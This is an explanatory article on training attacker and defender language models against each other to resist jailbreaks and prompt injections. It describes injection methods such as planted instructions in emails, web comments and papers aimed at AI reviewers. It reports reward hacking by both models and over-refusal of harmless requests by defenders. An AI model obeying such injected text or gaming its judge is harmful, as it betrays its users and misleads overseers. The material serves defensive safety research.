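# Training attacker and defender language models against each other in the cloud

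## What an attacker and defender training loop is

An attacker and defender training loop is a method of making a language model harder to misuse. Developers train one model, the attacker, to write inputs that make a second model, the defender, misbehave. They train the defender to resist those inputs while still doing legitimate work. A judge, which may be a third model or an ordinary program, decides whether each attack succeeded, and its decisions determine the rewards that both models learn from. Once the defender resists one kind of attack, the attacker gets no reward for repeating it and has to find another, which gives the defender something new to learn from. Training in which each model adapts to the other is called co-training.

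The attacker targets the defender model's behaviour, not a computer network, so it doesn't guess passwords or exploit faulty server software. It writes text, or in some set-ups makes an image, and succeeds if the defender then writes or does something it should not. When the defender is an agent, meaning a model that can send email, run commands or change files, the damage can be material, but the attack still works through the model's input.

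### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most loops train against one or both of two kinds of attack. The first is a jailbreak, in which a user's input gets a model to produce content it should refuse, such as instructions for a crime. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a very large loop at OpenAI, lists rewording, fictional role-play and indirection among the common methods. A good defender refuses or gives only the safe part of the answer.

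A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in text a model reads, to divert the model from its user's task. For example, a user asks an assistant to sort the morning's email, and one of the messages contains an instruction for the assistant to do something else. A good defender ignores that instruction and sorts the email. Wallace and colleagues call this an indirect injection. They also study direct injections, in which the user tries to override the application developer's rules, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN.

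Jailbreaks and prompt injections need different judges. A general classifier of harmful text can recognise many successful jailbreaks. But a prompt injection can aim at anything the user did not ask for, even something as harmless as a reply in the wrong language. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) points out that no single grader covers that range, and instead uses a language model to write many attack goals, each with its own test for success.

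### From human testers to a loop

Red teaming means attacking one's own side to find its weaknesses. The practice began in United States military simulations during the Cold War, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), and AI developers adopted the name. People did most of the early red teaming of language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's effort. Such collections are expensive and contain only the attacks that testers thought of.

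In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues gave the testers' job to a model. Their target was a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. They first prompted a language model for half a million questions, and a classifier marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, or more than 18,000 failures. Then they trained the questioner, rewarding it when the chatbot's reply was offensive, and the share rose above 40%. Its questions also became repetitive, and 78% of them contained the same word, because training had reinforced one pattern that worked. Perez and colleagues were looking for failures, and did not change the chatbot to fix them.

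The obvious fix, training the defender to resist a fixed set of collected attacks, makes it overfit to that set. It learns to resist those attacks but remains vulnerable to others. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of the available datasets. In the Microsoft study *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for adaptive attackers, who change their approach when they see what fails.

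In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight model on a fixed set of attacks and another against an attacker that kept learning. The first copy soon scored almost perfectly on the attacks in its set. But on a separate benchmark of disguised harmful requests, it still gave harmful answers 51% of the time, compared with 27% for the second copy and 74% for the original model. Both copies failed less than 1% of the time on plainly worded harmful requests, so the loop's advantage in this experiment was in handling disguised ones.

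### One iteration, from scenario to update

One of the goals that Beutel and colleagues give as an example is entirely harmless: persuade the user to take daily exercise. Suppose a user has asked the defender to summarise a web article on mending a bicycle tyre, and the attacker controls one reader's comment at the foot of the page. In roughly the order that Wallace and colleagues follow, the loop then runs like this:

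1. The program that runs the loop draws a scenario. This states the user's task, the one place where the attacker may write, and what counts as a successful attack, in this case a summary that urges daily exercise.
2. The attacker reads the scenario and writes a comment. At OpenAI it may try out drafts on the defender before it submits one, and the trainers discard those trial runs.
3. The program checks that the attack kept to the rules. If the attacker has somehow rewritten the article itself, which no passing commenter could do, its reward is 0.
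4. The defender reads the page, comment included, and writes its summary.
5. The judge answers two questions. Does the summary urge daily exercise? And does it tell the user how to mend a tyre? The attacker earns its reward if the exercise advice got in. The defender earns its own only if the advice stayed out and the summary is sound, so a reply that mentions neither exercise nor tyres earns nothing for either side.
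6. A training algorithm adjusts the weights of both models so that outputs which earned a high reward become more likely and the others less so.

A rollout is one complete exchange generated for training, from the attacker's comment to the judge's verdict. A step is one round of generating a batch of rollouts, scoring it and updating weights. An iteration is a full cycle that updates both models. It can take many steps, because some teams keep one model's weights fixed while they train the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues do this, switching which model they train after a set number of steps.

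The attacker and defender can be the same model. Liu and colleagues use one set of weights for both roles and give each role different instructions. This is self-play in the strict sense, though OpenAI also uses the term for separate models trained together.

The exercise comment would have to change over many iterations, because a blunt order to the summariser might work on the first day and fail on the second. Wallace and colleagues saw this pattern in a controlled run. The attacker's success rate rose as it found an approach, fell as the defender learned to resist it, and rose again when the attacker found a new one. Crude commands to disregard earlier instructions appeared early in training, while more elaborate attacks, such as text made to look like the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later.

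### How the models learn from rewards

The updates mostly use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward with no correct answer to copy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates it with a thermostat. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. It gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and over many trials it learns to switch the heater on when the room is cold. Its rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. With a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its input text. The reward is usually a single number for the whole output, and in the loop it comes from the judge.

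A raw reward is hard to learn from on its own because it depends on the difficulty of the scenario as well as the quality of the attack. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better an output did than comparable outputs. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) calculates the advantage by comparing several attempts by the model at the same scenario.

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

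Suppose the attacker writes eight comments for the bicycle page, and two of them get the exercise advice into the summary. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful comment has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the wording of the two successes more likely and that of the six failures less likely, but limits how far it pushes any one output. Rare successes count for more: if only one of the eight comments had worked, its advantage would have been about +2.65. Lambert notes that some variants don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to scenarios where nearly all attempts have the same result, though those can be the hard cases worth learning from.

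If all eight comments fail, or all eight succeed, there is nothing to compare, so Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The attacker and defender in a loop therefore have to stay reasonably well matched. If the defender stops every attack, the attacker gets no guidance on how to start winning and the defender has no failures to correct.

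Left to itself, a model trained by reward may drift a long way from where it began. It may repeat one trick endlessly, or lose the general abilities it had before, or find outputs that please the judge without being what anyone wanted, a problem known as reward hacking. The usual restraint is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the algorithm subtracts it from the reward:

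objective = average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to change in ways that increase reward. The monotonous attacker of Perez and colleagues came from the weakest penalty they tried. With the strongest penalty, the attacker won less often, but its questions were about as varied and as hard as those of paid human adversaries. Some teams have left the penalty out, including those behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

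Three other techniques come up constantly alongside reinforcement learning:

- Supervised fine-tuning gives the model finished examples and makes it more likely to produce text like them. Perez and colleagues trained their attacker this way on questions that had already worked, before they turned to rewards.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same input, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities. It needs no separate reward model, and in its basic form the pairs can come from a collection made beforehand.
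- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices, or adapters, in their place. For the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) gives a 10,000-fold cut in the number of weights to train and a threefold cut in graphics memory. Bullwinkel and colleagues use it for attacker and defender alike. Switching the adapters off gives them back the starting model, which they need for the KL penalty, at no extra cost in memory.

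### Safer and still useful

A defender that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks but useless. A training loop therefore has to reduce successful attacks without making the defender less useful. Liu and colleagues tested an existing safety-training method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that it removed nearly all harmful answers, but also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

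The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the failure the judge looks for. It can be counted per attempt, as the chance that a single attack works, or per scenario, as the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts works. The per-scenario rate rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of working, at least one of fifty attempts on the same scenario would work 87% of the time.

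The most familiar way a defender becomes less useful is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. The standard precaution is to include harmless requests in the training. Liu and colleagues give the attacker plain requests to rewrite, called seed prompts, and half of them are harmless. For example, a harmful seed prompt asks for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart asks for one that reads public files. The attacker disguises the harmful request and makes the harmless one look suspicious, and it also scores if the defender refuses the harmless one. Prompt-injection scenarios already include much of this protection, because the defender has a task to finish and the judge can check whether it did.

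The co-trained 14-billion-parameter model still answered more than 95% of harmless requests on two benchmarks, but its ordinary conversation became much worse. Its win rate against GPT-4o fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues raised the win rate to 38.1% by mixing in supervised fine-tuning on ordinary good answers, but the rate of harmful answers to disguised requests then rose from 27% to 37%.

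## Setting the scenarios, the judge and the rewards

Before training, developers must write the scenarios, choose a judge and decide how much reward each outcome earns. Both models will learn whatever earns reward, including behaviour that nobody meant to reward. For example, if harmless but useless text earns as much as useful text, the rewards won't train the defender to be useful.

### What the attacker controls and what counts as a failure

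In jailbreak training, the attacker usually plays the user and controls the whole message. In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues allow the attacker one message per exchange. In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues also train attackers that send up to five messages and read each reply before writing the next. In prompt-injection training, the attacker controls a much smaller part of the text, such as the reader's comment in the bicycle example. The program that runs the loop can enforce that limit by building the web page and inserting the attacker's text only in the one place it is allowed.

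Each scenario also has to define failure in a way that the judge can apply. Some failures leave a trace that an ordinary program can check. Suppose the defender is sorting a user's email, and the attacker has written one of the messages to get it to forward a bank statement to an outside address. The defender can send email only by calling a tool, so the program records every call and judges the attack by searching the record for that address. This check takes very little compute, gives the same verdict every time, and clever wording doesn't affect it. But it catches only what its author thought of. If it looks for the forwarding tool, it will miss a successful attack in which the defender pastes the statement into a new message. Checking whether the statement reached the address is therefore safer than checking for one way of sending it.

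Harmful text has no such trace. A list of banned words would flag a refusal that repeats the request and miss dangerous advice phrased in unusual words. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts judging harm with games, which have clear winning conditions, and with mathematics, which has objective standards of correctness. Whether a text is harmful depends on context and partly on opinion, so a language model has to judge it, and the judge's mistakes affect the training.

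Developers also have to decide whether the defender should simply refuse a harmful request or decline the harmful part and offer safe information on a related subject. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind of reply a deflection. Published reward schemes differ on which reply earns more.

### Self-RedTeam's rewards, term by term

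In Self-RedTeam both models write private reasoning before their public text, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees it. The usual judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion weights, which answers three yes-or-no questions about the public text. Is the attacker's prompt harmful? Is the defender's reply harmful? Is the reply a refusal? The rewards follow from those three labels and two further checks:

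defender's reward = harm term + refusal term + format term

attacker's reward = − harm term − refusal term + format term + faithfulness term

- The harm term is positive if the defender's reply is harmless and negative if it is harmful.
- The refusal term is positive if the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. It is negative if the defender answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one.
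- The format term is positive if a model keeps its private reasoning properly separate from its public text, and negative if it doesn't. Each model earns its own.
- The faithfulness term is positive if the attacker's rewritten prompt gets the same label, harmful or harmless, as the seed prompt it came from. If the label has changed, the term is negative.

The harm and refusal terms are zero-sum, so whatever one model gains from them, the other loses. The format and faithfulness terms are meant to keep the contest orderly.

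This example uses the two seed prompts mentioned earlier, one for a program that deletes government files and one for a program that reads public files. The formulas don't specify the size of each term, so the example uses illustrative values of 1 for harm, 0.5 for refusal, and 0.25 each for format and faithfulness. It assumes that both models follow the format and that the attacker rewrites each seed faithfully.

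| Seed | Defender's reply | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Writes the deleting program | −1 | −0.5 | −1.25 | +2.00 |
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +0.5 | +1.75 | −1.00 |
| Harmful | Explains how to protect files | +1 | −0.5 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Harmless | Writes the reading program | +1 | +0.5 | +1.75 | −1.00 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −0.5 | +0.75 | 0 |

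When the defender writes the deleting program, it loses 1 for harm and 0.5 for failing to refuse, but gains 0.25 for its format. The attacker gains 1 for the harm, 0.5 for the defender's failure to refuse, 0.25 for format and 0.25 for faithfulness.

The defender gets a lower reward for explaining how to protect files than for flatly refusing, unless the judge counts the explanation as a refusal. The scheme therefore discourages deflections. Tan and colleagues reverse this ranking, giving their defender −1 for a harmful reply, 0 for a simple refusal and +1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful.

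The labels also don't measure quality, so a careless one-line answer to the harmless seed gets the same 1.75 as a working program. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline in ordinary conversation they saw after training to this omission. In one experiment, on a Llama model whose built-in refusals had been removed, self-play cut the average length of replies on a conversation benchmark to a quarter of what it had been.

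### Why half of the prompts are harmless

With the values above, a defender that refused everything would earn the maximum reward of 1.75 each time if every training prompt were harmful. If half the prompts are harmless, its average falls to 1.25, while a defender that tells the two kinds apart still earns 1.75. The difference equals the size of the refusal term, so developers who see over-refusal can increase that term or add more harmless prompts.

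Self-RedTeam divides its prompts into four equal parts:

- 25% are plain harmful prompts, which go straight to the defender.
- 25% are harmful prompts that the attacker first rewrites.
- 25% are plain harmless prompts, which go straight to the defender.
- 25% are harmless prompts that the attacker first rewrites.

The plain prompts give the defender practice with the direct requests that most users make. Without the rewritten harmless prompts, every elaborate prompt would be harmful, and the defender could learn to refuse anything elaborate without considering what the user wanted.

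The theory behind Self-RedTeam shows why the harmless prompts matter so much. Liu and colleagues analyse an idealised game in which the defender gets −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a refusal and at least 0 for any other safe reply, while the attacker gets the negative of the defender's reward. They prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the two models reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If the defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average reward at −1. The defender could then raise its average to 0 by refusing everything, so the two models would not be at an equilibrium.

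The proof relies on the defender being able to refuse everything, which also weakens the theorem. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defender that always refuses can be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts to which no reply can earn the defender more than 0. The defender already gets 0 by refusing, so it gains nothing by changing. The attacker can't push a refusing defender's reward below 0, so it gains nothing by changing either. An ideal defender, which is safe on harmful prompts and as helpful as possible on the rest, can also be part of an equilibrium in which the attacker sends only malicious prompts. Both defenders earn 0 on those prompts, so their rewards can't be used to distinguish them.

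The actual loop differs from the idealised game because the program, not the attacker, sets the share of harmless seeds at half, and the refusal term penalises refusing them. Liu and colleagues treat such requirements as limits on the strategies each side may use, and the reward terms enforce those limits only approximately. They also point out that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Any usefulness in the trained defender must therefore come from the mix of prompts and the size of the reward terms.

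Even the balanced mix did not always prevent over-refusal. Llama-3.1-8B answered 98.4% of harmless requests written to look suspicious before training. It answered 85.2% after self-play, and only 52.8% when Liu and colleagues left out the private reasoning. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model still answered 94.8% without private reasoning, so how well the mix prevents over-refusal can depend on the model family.

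### Graded scores

A vague hint and a full set of instructions get the same yes-or-no label if the judge calls both harmful. Such labels also produce many groups of attempts with identical rewards, from which a model trained with GRPO learns nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead have GPT-4.1 grade each output from 0 to 1, which requires a call to a commercial model. The judge follows a rubric, a list of criteria to assess separately.

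Bullwinkel and colleagues' attack reward measures how well the defender's reply serves the attacker's objective, how harmful its content is and how much detail it gives. The attacker gets a reward only if the reply is on topic and is also either harmful or detailed. To enforce such conditions, they multiply criteria instead of averaging them. Suppose the attacker wants instructions for a crime and the defender replies with a long, detailed guide to growing tomatoes. If the reply scores 0 for relevance and 1 for detail, averaging the two scores would give the attack 0.5, while multiplying them gives 0.

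The attack reward depends only on what the defender wrote, so an attacker whose attempts all fail gets only zeros, which give it no guidance. A separate reward therefore scores the attacker's prompt on whether it stays faithful to the objective, follows the strategy in the attacker's instructions and makes sense. In longer conversations, the judge grades the attacker's messages as a series, including how well they build on one another.

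Attackers that reason before writing can receive a further reward for concise reasoning that stays on the task. Safety-trained models often identify the task as preparing an attack and hold back, which reduces this reward to zero. In a run with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen attacker, the reward was close to zero at first, but the attacker stopped holding back after about ten steps.

On harmful prompts, the defender's reward is 1 minus the attack reward. On harmless prompts, it gets a helpfulness reward based on the criteria for relevance and detail, but not harm. A thorough answer therefore gets a higher reward than a careless one, while Self-RedTeam's labels can't be used to distinguish the two. Bullwinkel and colleagues standardise each kind of reward separately before updating the weights, so that no one kind dominates.

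### Comparisons in place of scores

Paulus and colleagues doubt that a judge can reliably score replies one at a time. There is no correct answer to check a harmfulness score of 0.6 against, and a judge may score similar replies differently in different contexts. A model in training can exploit these inconsistencies. Paulus and colleagues also cite earlier research in which language models were better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one. Their method, AdvGame, therefore relies mainly on comparisons.

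For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two replies to each. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt, which is the better deflection if the seed was harmful and the reply that does more of what the user asked if it was harmless. The judge then compares the two prompts, each paired with its better reply, and picks the more successful attack.

A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, connects such choices to scores that nobody observes directly:

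probability that reply A beats reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each reply an even chance. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference matters, so if the judge scores every reply in a scenario too high by the same amount, the error cancels out. The defender can also learn from comparing two harmful replies, as long as one is less harmful than the other. However, comparisons don't give developers a direct measure of whether the winning reply was any good.

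Paulus and colleagues also reject the zero-sum rule, under which the attacker earns the opposite of the defender's reward. The attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. This would be too easy and would teach the defender little about harmful requests. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one. Gibberish counts as neither compliance nor deflection, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

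Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the three methods on a Qwen defender with 7 billion weights, using attackers of the same size. The AdvGame defender gave harmful answers to 8.5% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 31.7% for AdvGRPO and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. But it answered 81.2% of the requests in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, while the AdvGRPO defender answered 95.6%. The methods differ in their training algorithms as well as their judges, so these results don't isolate the effect of the comparisons.

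### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge may perform poorly on attacks that appear only later in training, so Tan and colleagues train the judge too. Each iteration of TriPlay-RL updates the attacker for 200 steps, then the defender for 50, then the judge for 50. The judge learns to sort replies into the three classes that determine the defender's reward: harmful, simple refusal, and safe and helpful.

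Other models supply the correct labels for training the judge. Several safety models of different kinds first classify each reply as safe or unsafe, then further models assess its usefulness, with a majority vote settling disagreements. The labelled exchanges come from the attacker and defender during their own training, so the judge's training data includes new attacks as they appear.

Tan and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on 3,000 labelled examples, for three sizes of model:

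| Size of judge | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion weights | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion weights | 97.0% | 98.2% |

Training helped every judge, but size made a much larger difference. The judge with 8 billion weights still misclassified more than a third of the examples after training, while the largest one was almost always right even before training. Judging by these figures, a team would gain more from starting with a capable judge than from improving a weak one.

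Training the judge also creates a risk that its errors will grow. If the judge wrongly classes some kind of evasive reply as helpful, the defender learns to produce more such replies, and they make up more of the judge's training data. The outside labels can correct the error, but only if most of the voting models classify these replies correctly. Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop may amplify such errors from one iteration to the next. A changing judge also makes scores from different iterations hard to compare, which is one reason to use an independent judge for the final tests.

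Over ten iterations, the share of attack attempts that succeeded against the 14-billion-weight defender fell on two public benchmarks, from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024 and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. Its reasoning scores changed little. Tan and colleagues did not isolate the effect of training the judge, because their experiments without the full loop removed the defender's training and the judge's together.

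It is also unclear whether TriPlay-RL's defender over-refuses. The training prompts came from 200 harmful requests, each combined with nine kinds of disguise, and TriPlay-RL relied on the higher reward for helpful replies to discourage needless refusals. The tests of usefulness covered reasoning, coding and following instructions, so they don't show how the defender treats harmless requests that sound dangerous.

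### How each side can exploit the judge

An attacker can cheat by changing the request. Given a harmless seed, it's supposed to provoke a needless refusal, but it may get a higher reward by making the request harmful and getting a harmful answer. With the illustrative values used earlier, its reward for doing this would be 1.50 even after the penalty for unfaithfulness, compared with 0 for a needless refusal. The faithfulness term would have to be larger than 1 for the needless refusal to get the higher reward. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share of its rewrites that were faithful fell to about 60%.

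Self-RedTeam's check also compares only labels, so a harmful request about one crime can turn into a harmful request about another and still pass. If the seed was harmless, an attacker's refusal to write an attack may pass too, because a refusal is also harmless. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write 25% of its attacks, although Qwen models almost never refused.

Other methods check faithfulness more strictly. Tan and colleagues give the attacker its faithfulness reward only if a language model confirms that the rewritten prompt keeps the original meaning and goal. In AdvGame, a faithful prompt always beats an unfaithful one, however well the unfaithful one worked, and the judge treats two unfaithful prompts as a tie. The defender's two replies to an unfaithful prompt also count as a tie, because it's no longer clear which kind of reply was right.

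In longer conversations, an attacker may start answering the harmful request itself. The judge might then rate the defender's reply as harmful even if the defender only repeated or tidied the attacker's text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this was common. Their program searches the attacker's messages for signs of a finished answer, such as blocks of code, headings and numbered lists, and sets the reward for the prompt to zero if these show that the attacker is answering. The check is quick but crude, since a genuine attack might also contain a numbered list.

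The defender can also cheat, for example by switching to another language, which may lead the judge to misread its reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the defender's reward to zero if the request was in English and more than 30% of the letters in the reply were from a non-Latin script. This rule catches a switch to Russian or Chinese but not to French.

The simplest way for the defender to exploit its reward is to refuse every request, and the main safeguard is to include harmless prompts. Developers should also track the share of harmless requests the defender answers on more than one benchmark, because a single benchmark can miss most of the damage. The safety-trained Llama model mentioned earlier refused nearly every harmless request on XSTest but answered 82.4% of those on another benchmark.

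### Changing the judge

These checks catch only known tricks, so a defender might still learn to exploit flaws in one judge that nobody has noticed. To test for this, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model twice, once with WildGuard as the judge and once with Qwen3Guard, a newer classifier from a different developer. They evaluated the results with WildGuard. If the original gains had come from exploiting flaws in WildGuard, the defender trained with Qwen3Guard should have done worse.

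The defender trained with Qwen3Guard did slightly better than the one trained with WildGuard on eight of the 11 safety measures that Liu and colleagues compared, and equally well on one. For example, the untrained model gave harmful answers to 86.4% of disguised harmful requests. Training with WildGuard cut this to 48.9%, and training with Qwen3Guard cut it to 44.1%.

The other two benchmarks measured how often the defender answered harmless requests, and its rate fell slightly on both, from 97.9% to 97.6% and from 96.0% to 94.9%. Qwen3Guard may have made the defender a little more cautious as well as safer. The result is good evidence that the training doesn't depend on WildGuard alone, but it comes from one model, and swapping the classifiers can't reveal a mistake that both make.

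## Choosing how the two models learn from each other

Developers have to decide whether to use one model for both roles or two separate models, and how often each side learns from the other. Some train the attacker for a long round, then the defender, and repeat, while others update both at every step. An opponent that doesn't change is easier to learn against, but the model in training may overfit to it.

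### Long rounds against a frozen opponent

MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming), which Ge and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early loop of this kind. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the methods that began to update both models in turn but still relied on partly fixed or previously collected attacks.

Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeReview*, use long rounds to protect a model that reviews scientific papers. A dishonest author can hide text in a paper that tells an AI reviewer to give it a high score, which is a prompt injection. The defender is a reviewing model with 14 billion weights, and the attacker is a Qwen model with 4 billion. Each iteration runs like this:

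1. The frozen reviewer scores each paper as the author wrote it.
2. The attacker writes eight injections for the paper, and the program inserts each one into a separate copy.
3. The reviewer scores the eight copies. The attacker's reward is the rise in the score, so the loop needs no separate judge.
4. GRPO updates the attacker. Steps 1 to 4 repeat until the attacker stops improving.
5. The finished attacker writes a fresh set of injections, so that the reviewer won't learn from the weaker attempts made along the way.
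6. DPO updates the reviewer. For each altered paper, the preferred answer is the review of the clean copy, and the rejected answer is the review of the altered one.

Both models start each round from their latest weights, and the KL penalty measures distance from those same weights. This limits how much a model can change in one round, but the changes can add up over many rounds. The last step teaches the reviewer to ignore injections but not to review well, because its review of the clean copy counts as the preferred answer even when that review is unfair.

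To see whether repeating the rounds helped, Xin and colleagues trained another reviewer only once, on attacks from the first round. They tested both reviewers on 1,286 papers from a different conference. Under attack, the original reviewer accepted 48.3% of the papers that deserved rejection. One round of training reduced this to 40.5%, and repeated rounds reduced it to 38.2%, still well above the 30.1% that the original reviewer accepted when nobody attacked it. Repeated rounds helped more with ranking, where the correlation between the reviewer's scores and the true scores was 0.409, compared with 0.343 after one round. But the reviewer in the repeated rounds also had more training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the attacker adapting.

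Long rounds are simple to run because only one model trains at a time. Each model can use a different algorithm, and developers can inspect the results before the next round. However, the defender may spend a whole round learning from an attacker that no longer adapts to it. Paulus and colleagues tested a defender from a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, which alternates between training the two models for two iterations and retrains the defender from scratch each time. The defender gave harmful answers to only 0.1% of disguised harmful requests, but it answered only 11.2% of disguised harmless ones. Other features of the method, rather than the long rounds, may have caused this over-refusal.

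### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single set of weights, and both roles learn at every step. A step of Liu and colleagues' algorithm runs as follows:

1. The program freezes a copy of the current weights to generate text with.
2. It draws a batch of seed prompts and gives half of them to the model along with the attacker's instructions. The model reasons privately and then rewrites them.
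3. The same model, now under the defender's instructions, reasons privately and answers every prompt.
4. The judge labels each exchange, and the program works out a reward for each role.
5. The program converts the rewards into advantages, separately for each role.
6. It updates the weights on a mixture of the attacker's and defender's outputs.

The update uses REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO that generates one output per prompt and compares it with the rest of the batch. It calculates an advantage for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at one time:

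advantage at token t = reward − β × (sum, from t to the end, of log(current probability ÷ starting probability))

normalised advantage = (advantage − average for that role) ÷ standard deviation for that role

The sum over tokens is the KL penalty, and β is 0.01. The second line matters because the two roles usually earn very different rewards. Suppose five attacks on harmful seeds produce three refusals, one harmful program and one explanation of how to protect files. With the illustrative values used earlier, the attacker's average reward is −0.20 and the defender's is 0.95, while the average of all ten rewards is 0.375. The attack that led to the explanation earned 0, which is above the attacker's average but below the joint average. Using the joint average would therefore make the update discourage that attack. Liu and colleagues found separate normalisation critical for learning both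 roles with one model.

They tested the whole setup on Qwen2.5-14B. Some versions also trained on 30,000 ordinary chat examples, with answers written by the original model. The first two result columns in the table give the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. WildJailbreak is the benchmark of disguised requests from the earlier comparisons, and HarmBench is a collection of known jailbreaks.

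| Training | WildJailbreak, harmful answers | HarmBench, harmful answers | WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | Chat win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 3.1% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| Fixed prompts and chat data | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
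| Self-play and chat data | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play produced a safer defender than fixed prompts, with or without the chat data. Adding the chat data reduced the gap between them on WildJailbreak from 24 points to 13. It removed the gap on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. There, the rate of harmful answers was 10.4% for fixed prompts and 10.6% for self-play.

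The comparison has a weakness, because the defender trained on fixed prompts may never have practised on disguised requests. Liu and colleagues describe the fixed set as attacks, but their account of the data suggests that it held only plain requests, since they kept WildJailbreak's disguised ones for testing. Some of the benefit of self-play may therefore come from seeing any disguises at all, which a fixed collection of them might also have provided.

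The table also gives reason to doubt that the game itself made the model worse at conversation. Training on fixed prompts lowered the win rate almost as much as self-play did, and self-play without private reasoning didn't lower it. The private reasoning was probably part of the cause, but removing it isn't a general solution, because the Llama model refused far more harmless requests without it.

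Self-play needs no more graphics memory than training the defender alone. The attacker also starts each step with the latest updates to the shared weights.

### Testing the equilibrium theorem

One argument for self-play is the theorem that a defender at a Nash equilibrium is safe against every prompt. The proof, described earlier, is that if any prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could keep sending it, and the defender would do better by refusing everything.

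"Safe" here means safe according to the judge, so a defender at equilibrium can still give any kind of harmful reply that the judge misses. The results suggest that training didn't reach an equilibrium. At an equilibrium of the idealised game, the judge would rate no answer to any prompt as harmful, but the self-play defender still gave harmful answers to 27.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests.

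The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, but a language model samples its replies. Suppose that, for some unusual prompt, a helpful reply earns 1 and a harmful one earns −1. If the defender replies helpfully 70% of the time and harmfully 30% of the time, its average reward is 0.4. If the defender can earn no more than 0 on other prompts, the attacker gains nothing by sending the unusual one, so an equilibrium can include a defender that sometimes answers it harmfully.

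Wen and colleagues avoid the problem with a stricter condition, called a subgame perfect equilibrium. The defender must give the best available reply to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. If a safe refusal is always available, every reply the defender might sample must then score at least as high as the refusal. La Malfa and colleagues showed that a defender that refuses everything can satisfy the original condition. The stricter condition also excludes that defender, as long as the judge scores a helpful answer to a harmless prompt above a refusal. But it is even harder to meet in training, because a defender gets no direct practice on prompts that never come up.

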